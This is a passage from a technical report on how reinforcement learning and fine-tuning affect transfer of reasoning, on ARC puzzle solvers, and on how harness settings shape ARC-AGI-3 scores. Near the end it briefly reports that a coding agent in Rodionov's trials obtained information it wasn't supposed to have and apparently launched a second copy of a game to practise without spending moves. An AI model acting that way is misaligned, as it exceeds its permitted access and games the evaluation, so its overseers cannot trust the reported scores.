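Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, try to reconcile these findings. (This is a different Cheng from the one behind the GURU experiments.) They used Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which isn't strictly a base model because it had already had instruction training. They trained each model with 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. For comparison, they also trained each by SFT on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows some of their results.

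| Test | Qwen before | Qwen RLVR | Qwen SFT | Gemma before | Gemma RLVR | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 63.0% | 25.9% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 18.8% | 30.5% | 30.8% | 8.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 56.1% | 38.1% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
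| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 9.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 22.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 23.9% |

The training problems alone don't determine what transfers. After the same RLVR training, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four. In science, planning and tool use, their scores moved in opposite directions. SFT did more damage, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten, though its learning rate was again 50 times higher.

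Huan and colleagues reported gains on all twelve of their tests after training the same starting model on nearly the same number of problems. Here, RLVR lowered Qwen's scores for following instructions and spotting invented facts. It raised the AIME 2024 score to only 33.1%, compared with 55.7% in the earlier study, so details of the training must matter too.

Some of the losses occur because the model fails to stop, not because it loses skill. In one ToolUse task, Qwen made the correct call both before and after training. After training, though, it went on to simulate a further exchange and repeat the call, so its answer was counted as wrong.

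To measure coverage, Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in six tests. These are Qwen's results before and after the mathematics training.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
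| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (moving boxes to targets) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Coverage fell on three tests and rose on three, but most of these changes are weak evidence. Each AIME change comes from two questions, and the researchers' significance test gives p = 0.5 for both. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model with 1,024 attempts at each question could get every question right by guessing.

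BoxNet is the exception. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 17 more of the 100 BoxNet puzzles, and Gemma's coverage rose from 16 to 30 puzzles even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. One puzzle required moving three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. Gemma failed it in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 afterwards.

The researchers also collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 problems, both before and after training. An AI model sorted the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits sharpening. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. The base model may already have been able to use these strategies, because a strategy that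 it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

### A theory of strategy choice

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model that first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training changes how often the model picks each strategy on the practised problems. The more the internal representations of a practised problem and another problem overlap, the more this change carries over. Suppose training on one problem raises the odds of one strategy over another from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. With an overlap of 0.5, the odds on a new problem rise by the square root of 81, or ninefold, and with no overlap they don't change.

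If training continues to its limit, the model uses only the strategies that training favours most for the new problem, in the same proportions to one another as before. For example, a base model might approach a puzzle by calculation 50% of the time, enumeration 30% and elimination 20%. If training most favours enumeration and elimination, but only elimination works on this puzzle, the model's chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 20% to 0.2/0.5 = 40%. If only calculation works, the same training reduces that chance from 50% to zero.

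The theory could also explain why SFT causes more forgetting. RLVR strengthens every strategy that works on a practised problem, whereas SFT strengthens only the one in the worked solution. Forgetting may have been worse in Gemma because its worked solutions came from a Qwen model, which tends to solve problems differently.

Training can raise or lower coverage just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to changes on problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes an existing strategy more common, so that the chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 87%. If training suppresses a rare strategy that a problem needs, the model no longer solves that problem. This would explain why Yue and colleagues mostly saw losses on tests that the base model already covered well,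 while ProRL reported gains on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded.

This reconciliation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether RLVR creates new strategies, because the theory assumes a fixed list of them. The theory shows only that wider coverage doesn't require new strategies. The researchers also don't measure the overlap between real tasks, so the theory can explain why mathematics helped with BoxNet but couldn't have predicted it.

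Cheng, Huang and colleagues also use the theory to explain how scores grow with computing. They fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps:

log-linear: score = starting score + b × log(compute / reference compute)

log-sigmoid: score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The log-linear curve rises by the same amount each time computing doubles, about 3.9 points for Qwen on AIME 2024, while the other curve levels off. The researchers derive both as approximations that hold over a limited stretch of training. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve. A second run, which included 5,000 programming problems, levelled off. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, so steady progress in mathematics is a poor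 guide to how much will transfer.

### Puzzles whose rules are absent from the training text

Even if RLVR can only sharpen existing abilities, mathematics training could help with a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere in the training text, because a new rule can consist of familiar parts. The lone-cell puzzle at the start of this report requires recognising a shape, comparing colours and eliminating hypotheses. A base model may do each of these fairly often without ever having met their combination. Mathematics training could make these steps more reliable, and at least one of them, elimination, is common in mathematics.

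It is less certain that the model would then combine these skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed at problems that required two of them together, and scored near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. If this holds for grid puzzles, mathematics training should help more with familiar rules than with the combined rules of ARC-AGI-2.

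Sharpening may matter more for ARC scores than the dispute over coverage suggests, because ARC grid puzzles allow only two attempts. A model that finds the answer once in 200 tries has about a 1% chance of solving the puzzle, while one that finds it half the time has a 75% chance. A large rise in ARC scores therefore needn't involve any new ability, and a score near zero doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to solve the puzzles.

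None of these studies measured pass@k on ARC puzzles before and after mathematics training. The results would be unusually easy to interpret because blind guessing can't succeed when even a small output grid of 4 by 5 cells has 10^20 possible colourings. If the base model solved many puzzles in 1,000 attempts but mathematics training left its two-attempt score unchanged, the obstacle would be transfer between the tasks. If the base model solved none, it would either lack the necessary steps or combine them too rarely for the test to detect.

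BoxNet and Manufactoria come closest to such a test, but each leaves out part of the problem. BoxNet shows that mathematics training can widen coverage on a puzzle, but its instructions state the goal and the rules, which an ARC player has to discover. The Manufactoria model mastered puzzles in a language absent from its training text, but it did so by practising 742 puzzles of the same family with partial credit. Sun and colleagues report that skills learned this way carried over to harder and recombined versions of a task, but much less to versions that needed a different kind of solution.

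## Experiments that train on puzzles and test elsewhere

If training on mathematics strengthens general habits such as checking a step or eliminating a hypothesis, then training on puzzles that need the same habits should improve a model's mathematics. In the cleanest experiment on this, a model did get better at mathematics after puzzle training, but on most tests nearly all of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's solutions. When the model later became twice as good at the puzzles, its mathematics barely changed. A good puzzle score also needn't reflect any general ability, since researchers have built systems that solve many ARC puzzles but can do nothing else.

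### From logic puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four logic puzzles from a collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. In one of them, Bridges, the solver joins numbered islands with bridges, at most two between any pair, until each island has as many bridges as its number. An island marked 3 with only two neighbours must have at least one bridge to each. The other three involve shading cells to match counts, placing monsters among mirrors and dividing a grid into symmetrical regions. These puzzles come with their rules, whereas an ARC player has to infer the rules from examples, so the experiment is about deduction.

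The researchers started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model whose earlier training included mathematics, and added no more mathematics themselves. The model solved no puzzles at first, so they first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model. They then used reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that updates the model based on whole answers rather than single tokens and proved more stable on answers of 25,000 tokens or more. The reward included partial credit equal to the cube of the share of correct cells, with extra weight for cells the model had to fill in. A board that was half right by this measure received an eighth of the partial credit.

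They ran the reinforcement learning twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a bonus for unusual solutions. The puzzle row below shows the average score on the four training puzzles. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-level problems with an easy and a hard tier.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After ordinary RL | After RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised puzzles, pass@1 | 0% | 32% | 64% | 57% |
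| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 9.4% | 27.0% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 34.0% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| OlymMATH-Easy, pass@1 | 3.2% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| OlymMATH-Easy, pass@32 | 33.9% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 16.0% | 23.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% |

SFT on puzzle solutions nearly tripled the model's accuracy on AIME 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled its accuracy on the puzzles but added under 3 points on AIME. On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, the model got 86 of 3,200 attempts right before reinforcement learning and 91 after it. The pattern was similar on two parts of the OMEGA benchmark, one testing the ability to combine skills and the other the ability to find a new kind of strategy. SFT raised pass@32 by 12 points on each, while ordinary reinforcement learning left the first score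 unchanged and lowered the second by 1 point.

So most of the transfer came from the stage in which the model copied DeepSeek's solutions, which makes it hard to attribute the transfer to the puzzles. DeepSeek had trained its reasoning models on mathematics as well, so even their solutions to Bridges puzzles can contain reasoning habits learned elsewhere. The starting model had hardly any such habits. Its answers to hard mathematics problems contained about three distinct steps on average, compared with about twenty after SFT. It may simply have learned to reason at length. That kind of deliberation is useful on an olympiad problem, but Huan and colleagues' SFT model also carried it over from mathematics to a resignation email, where it was out of place.

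No comparison model was trained on DeepSeek's long solutions to problems unlike both puzzles and mathematics, such as legal questions. If such a model improved as much at mathematics, the gain would not be specific to training on puzzles. This is plausible, because Hu and colleagues found that practice on knowledge questions improved performance in mathematics.

OlymMATH-Hard is the exception, because pass@32 kept rising during reinforcement learning. The number of right answers hardly grew, but they were spread over more problems. Maniparambil and colleagues take this as evidence that puzzle training raised the limit of what the model can solve, the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw after training on mathematics. The full rise from 16 problems to 36 is too large to be luck. The rise of six problems from ordinary reinforcement learning is much weaker evidence, because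 a problem that the model solves once in 32 attempts on average still has a 36% chance of going unsolved in any set of 32.

Earlier studies also reported gains in mathematics from puzzle training, but Maniparambil and colleagues point out weaknesses in each. *Enigmata* (2025) trained on 36 kinds of puzzle but mixed mathematics problems into both stages of training. *Logic-RL* (2025) and *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) used only puzzles, but mainly measured pass@1 on contests no harder than AIME 2024. Their results therefore can't show whether the models learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on ones they could already solve.

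### Which reasoning steps carried over

To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues cut the models' answers into passages and sorted each passage into one of nine classes:

| Class | What the model does in the passage |
|---|---|
| Plan | Chooses a general approach |
| Set-up | Introduces notation or helper quantities |
| Enumerate | Lists cases or candidates |
| Hypothesise | Makes a tentative claim in order to test it |
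| Compute | Calculates or manipulates expressions |
| Check | Compares a result with the conditions |
| Backtrack | Rejects a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point |
| Summarise | Gathers partial results |
| Other | Formatting and filler |

Two larger language models labelled 35,000 passages, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate those labels. The small model had an F1 score of 0.80 against them, where 1 means perfect agreement, so the counts below contain a fair number of errors. These counts are averages per answer on OlymMATH-Hard.

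| | Before | After SFT | After ordinary RL | After RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesise | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtrack | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest unbroken run of set-up, compute and check | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on puzzles led the model to hypothesise and backtrack in mathematics, which it had almost never done before. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut both behaviours by 70% to 80% and doubled the length of the stretches in which the model only calculated and checked. On the puzzles, it cut both behaviours by 95% to 98%.

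According to the researchers, detours stop helping once a model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, so training then favours answers that carry the first approach through to the end. This habit hurts on hard olympiad problems, where the first approach often fails. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's failed answers contained longer runs of calculation than its successful ones, as one would expect if it kept pursuing approaches that didn't work. Suppressing detours can't have done much damage overall, though, since the model solved six more hard problems after this stage than before it.

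Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a similar narrowing after training on mathematics, with a fall in the average number of strategies per problem. Reinforcement learning may therefore narrow a model's approach whatever the subject. If so, long training on either mathematics or puzzles could leave a model less prepared for an unfamiliar task than shorter training would.

### A bonus for unusual solutions

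The remedy was to reward correct answers that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the SFT model assigns a probability to every token of an answer, and less probable tokens get higher surprise scores. The answer's novelty is the average score of its 100 most surprising tokens. An average over the whole answer would hardly vary from answer to answer, because most of the roughly 25,000 tokens in each are predictable.

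The method then compares correct answers to the same puzzle:

bonus = 0.1 × (novelty − mean novelty) / standard deviation

It limits the fraction to between −2 and 2, and wrong answers get no bonus. Suppose four answers are correct, with novelty scores of 5, 5, 5 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the unusual answer gets an extra 0.17 and each of the others loses 0.06. Correctness still affects the reward far more than novelty does, but among correct answers the model no longer gains by always using the same method.

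The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypothesising to about 60% of its earlier level. With the bonus, the model solved 36 problems on OlymMATH-Hard, seven more than after ordinary reinforcement learning. This difference could be due to chance. Of the problems solved, 20 were solved by both models, 16 only by the model with the bonus and nine only by the model without it. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the bonus, because the researchers reported that run's results from the point in training where it scored best in mathematics.

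The link between backtracking and success is even weaker. On those 16 problems, the model gave 24 right answers in 512 attempts, so it solved at least eight of the problems exactly once. A hypothesis and a backtrack appeared close together in three of the 24 right answers and eight of the 488 wrong ones. The rate is higher among the right answers, but the other 21 lacked the pattern. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the step counts as a diagnostic tool, not as proof of what caused each solution.

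Skill at the practised puzzles was a poor guide to how much a model had gained elsewhere. The run with the bonus did worse on those puzzles than ordinary reinforcement learning, both on Bridges (46.0% against 79.5%) and on average, yet it did at least as well in mathematics.

### Solving grids without any other skill

A model can also solve abstract puzzles without being able to do mathematics. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model in the experiment above. It was not trained on text and can't answer questions in words. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. TRM and Cognizant's small model both scored higher than o3 on ARC-AGI-2.

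TRM works by repeatedly correcting a draft. It holds the puzzle, a current answer and a block of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, the network updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses them to revise the answer. On the lone-cell puzzle, for example, an early draft might copy the T-shape in its old colour, and a later round might recolour it and delete the lone cell. Training corrects the draft after each round, so the network learns to improve a flawed answer and needn't produce the whole grid in one pass. Reusing the same weights in every round lets a small network carry out a long calculation.

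CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no prior training. Its 76,000 parameters start at random values for each puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card to produce its answer. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC relies on the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. Writing out a grid of 4 by 5 cells in ten colours takes about 66 bits, so the three example outputs of the lone-cell puzzle take about 199. The rule "give the shape the lone cell's colour and delete that cell" reproduces all three from their inputs, so the description need only be as long as the rule. "Drop every colour number by one and delete the lone cell" is also short, but it needs a correction for the third example. CompressARC adjusts its network's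 weights rather than writing rules in words. The adjustments reduce a quantity that stands for the length of the description, which covers both the network and whatever the network fails to predict. The compressed description then generates the missing output grid.

CompressARC was trained on no puzzle other than the one it was solving, so practice can't explain its 20% score. Much of that score is due to its designers, who built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way. The network doesn't have to learn that a rule for red shapes also works for blue ones. In the terms of Chollet's 2019 paper, this is built-in knowledge, which can increase skill just as practice can.

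Several other small systems confirm that general ability isn't necessary for a respectable score.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | The single puzzle being solved | 20% | 4% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | Grid puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | Grid puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's model, 75 million parameters | Grid puzzles | 76% | 17% |

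The percentages come from different sets of tasks, so small differences mean little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on. He says that every concept needed in the evaluation set already appears in the training set. On that view, ARC-AGI-1 mostly tests whether a system can recognise and recombine a limited set of concepts. Cognizant credits its score partly to preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which a language model has to reconstruct when it reads a grid as a string of digits.

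All four systems scored four to seven times as high on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2. The combined rules in ARC-AGI-2 evidently make narrow methods less effective, but not useless. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

Solving some abstract puzzles doesn't even require a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for basic concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

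A high ARC score doesn't show that a model reasons well in general, since a network that can only solve grid puzzles can get one. A low score is also poor evidence that a model reasons badly. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the 32-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved only 2.3% of ARC-AGI-1, while CompressARC solved about nine times as many puzzles with a network some 400,000 times smaller. That gap is weak evidence that CompressARC reasons better, because the larger model lacks a design suited to grids, which CompressARC has.

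None of this shows that the largest language models solve puzzles in the same narrow way. Two systems can get the same score by different means, and a general ability would also produce high scores.

### How the competition winners trained

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. Chollet and colleagues credit it with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Unlike CompressARC, these systems start from a pretrained network.

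A puzzle offers only a few examples and its real answer is hidden, so a system can make practice puzzles by hiding answers it knows. With the lone-cell puzzle, the system shows the model the first two example pairs and trains it to produce the third output. Hiding each output in turn gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting each one gives eight versions, and the nine colours other than the background can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. After brief training on a sample of these variants, the model attempts the test grid.

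Rearranging the colours also discourages false rules. "Drop by one" fits the first two examples only because 3 happens to become 2 and 5 to become 4. If 3 is changed to 7 and 2 to 1 throughout the puzzle, "drop by one" no longer fits both examples, but the lone-cell rule still works.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, combined this method with a large supply of synthetic puzzles. A developer can make such puzzles by writing a program that draws a random shape and a lone cell, applies the rule and records the result. One program yields thousands of examples of a single rule, and a collection of them covers many rules. NVIDIA, which employs the team's two members, says that they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the system also included components based on TRM.

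NVARC therefore reached 24% by practising grids before the contest and then each puzzle during it. The model may also have drawn on earlier training, so we can't tell from the score how much the practice contributed by itself. The later 35.69% is more informative because it came from a model trained from scratch, which had no mathematics to transfer. AlexNot and NVARC also have different strengths. Case and Danger combined them and reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either system had scored alone.

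Yi-Chia Chen, who won the contest in 2026 with 91.25%, developed her system with Simon Frieder. His Fields Model Initiative builds open AI models for mathematics, but her system did not necessarily contain one. Faisal attributes the year's progress in the contest to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not name the model Chen started from. If it was a general reasoning model, it had probably practised mathematics extensively, and transfer from mathematics could have contributed to the 91.25%. Such transfer would have been impossible if the model had learned only from grids. Running the same software with two base models, one trained on mathematics and one not, would measure the contribution.

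### Signs that large models know the format

Competitors openly train their models on ARC puzzles, but the companies behind the largest models rarely say whether they do too. The evidence therefore has to come from how those models behave.

The clearest sign comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested it, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours and showed the grids only as numbers. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. ARC's own display uses those colours for 3 and 6. The model is unlikely to have taken them from another common numbering, such as the standard codes for coloured text on a computer terminal, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

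Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training. This could have happened without anyone intending to train for the test, because the public puzzles and many discussions of them have been online for years. It also doesn't suggest that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. They worry that the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough for practice on one to help with the other, even if the model memorises nothing. They call this a new form of overfitting and admit that they can't say how much it raises scores. Knowing that 3 is green wouldn't help much by itself, but it is evidence of wider exposure to ARC data. We can't tell from it whether the model saw a few hundred puzzles or practised on millions.

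The best outside check on ARC-AGI-3 results is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 gained far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

A player can't discover a game's rules by experiment before pressing a key, so in the first game Opus 5 must have recognised something it already knew. Ning says the pattern fits training on data specific to this kind of game. It would also fit more ordinary experience, like that of the player in Liu and colleagues' study who was reminded of the Mario games.

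Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that a game built from familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that a worse result on one unusual game may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. He expects developers to train for the best-known test first, then cover a wider range of tasks as researchers add unusual cases. He says this happened with programming benchmarks.

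The two gains are also hard to compare because the scales differ. The ARC-AGI-3 formula squares efficiency, so a model that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score on a level. If Witness rewards efficiency less steeply, the same improvement in play would raise the score less there.

Format-specific training could plausibly explain part of Opus 5's jump, but a worse result on one game can't establish that, and Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on. Testing both the old model and the new one on many unfamiliar games would show how far the improvement extends. If Opus 5 improved mainly on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, that would suggest near transfer from practice. An equal gain on all the games would be much harder to explain that way.

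## What happens when the test set-up changes and the model does not

Practice on similar games may explain part of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, but a score can also jump when only the test set-up changes. In that case, the lower score reflected the set-up as well as the model's reasoning.

The high score isn't necessarily the right one, because a harness that contained the solution to every game would take any model to 100%. So it matters whether a change removes an obstacle that has little to do with reasoning or supplies part of the answer.

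### Memory between moves

When a model solves a contest problem, it writes all its reasoning in one response, and each step can build on the earlier ones. A game of ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of responses, one for each move. The official harness of July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them. A comparison of mathematics and game scores was therefore partly a comparison of how well the model reasoned with and without access to its earlier reasoning.

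The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full frame of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 frames at a time. The successful players in Liu and colleagues' study needed about 950 actions per game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing both settings for GPT-5.6 (in full, GPT-5.6 Sol). The new harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced old material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model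 on the Foundation's leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games by the same formula. By that estimate, the new settings narrowed the gap between the model and the average tester from about 35 points to 10. OpenAI had an interest in the result. It also gives only one figure for the two changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

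The right baseline for GPT-5.6's 38.3% is 13.3%, because its better-known score of 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which also comes from the semi-private games, so the two figures can't show which model is better.

ARC Prize replied that, to keep comparisons fair, its official scores use one standard approach without company-specific settings. But according to The Decoder, François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Companies could use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This distinction is also useful for studying transfer, because a general memory setting can't contain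 the rules of a game.

### Two scores for the same model

By September, the Foundation was publishing scores from both kinds of set-up. GPT-6 Astra's best-known scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, were obtained at different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize also gives scores and total costs at matching levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in score |
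|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |

Raising the effort from medium to max added 24 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter harness. The likely reason is that the model uses much of its effort in the Standard harness rediscovering what it had already worked out. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures that fit this explanation. In the 167 cases where Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

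She also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting switches off hidden reasoning, the harness had little of it to preserve, so most of Astra's advantage there must come from a fuller record of the game or from working that the model wrote into its visible replies. For Astra at least, the record of the game may matter more than preserved reasoning.

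Among later models, the Provider Adapter harness adds 16.5 points to the score of Claude Fable 5.2, 29.7 to that of GPT-6.2 Astra and 47.7 to that of Gemini 4 Argon. All three score above 97% with it, so their scores on the Standard harness now differ mainly because of how well they manage with their own notes. Taking good notes is a different skill from working out the rules of a game. The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline.

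But better memory can't explain all the progress of 2026. In the Standard harness, the semi-private score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra eight weeks later. With memory preserved, GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. Changing the model therefore raised the score by about 55 points or more in either set-up.

### Writing the rules as a program

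Some harnesses also give the model a method to follow. Schema, released in July 2026, has the model write the rules of each game as a program and check it against the moves already made. Suppose the model presses a key five times and a block moves one cell to the right each time. The rule "this key moves the block one cell right" reproduces all five results. On the sixth press the block stops at a wall, so the program predicts the wrong frame and the model has to add a rule about walls. Once the program reproduces all the recorded moves, the model can test plans in it without using up real moves.

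westurner, a user of the forum Hacker News, quotes Schema's announcement, which claims 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6. These scores are self-reported. They also count the better of two runs for any game on which the first run scored below 80, which favours the system.

The Schema scores don't isolate the effect of program-writing, because the harness changed other things too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests that effect by comparing four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. All four ran in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex with files, a command line and Python. The first version only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third was also prompted repeatedly to simplify that program, for instance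 by replacing special cases with a shared rule. The fourth also got ready-made testing tools and instructions to make the program reproduce every cell of every recorded frame.

| Model and effort | Description only | With program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
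| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The full procedure scored highest in every row, but its average lead over the plain description was only about 7 points. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the score by about 24 points. Requiring a program without testing it lowered the score in three of the four rows, perhaps because maintaining the program takes effort and a wrong program misleads the planning. Each agent played each game only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

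With GPT-5.6 at max effort, the description-only version finished every level of every public game, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness. The improvement therefore didn't depend on a special method for discovering rules. It could have come from the continuing conversation, the files, the ability to run code, or the prompts, which included instructions such as explaining each failure before trying again. Rodionov didn't vary these separately.

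GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the public games, so their training data could have included the games. Rodionov removed the games' names and every mention of ARC to make them harder to recognise, but a model might still recognise a game from its frames. This is less of a concern for GPT-5.4, which came out before the Foundation had published most of the games. It scored 0.26% on the semi-private games at launch and between 31% and 54% on the public games in Codex. The public games are easier, but that can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold, since GPT-5.6's two official scores, 13.3% and 7.8%, differ by less than a factor of two.

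A coding agent can also find shortcuts that have nothing to do with reasoning. In trials for an earlier article, Rodionov's agent obtained information it wasn't supposed to have, and it apparently started a second copy of a game, where it could practise without using up moves. He blocked these shortcuts before the main study. Readers of other self-reported scores seldom know whether the developers checked for them.

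### When a harness supplies the missing ability

The Foundation bases its case against specialised harnesses partly on a test it ran before launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, showed them only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called Duke. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without Duke. The Foundation concluded that a harness can work very well on games its builders have seen but not help on unfamiliar ones.

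The example supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to. The game tr87 isn't one of the three that the Foundation says it showed the researchers, so the contrast may be between a game that happens to suit the harness and one that doesn't. Although few people finish bp35, most testers got through several of its levels, so a score of 0% is a real failure. But one failure can't show that harnesses in general don't carry over.

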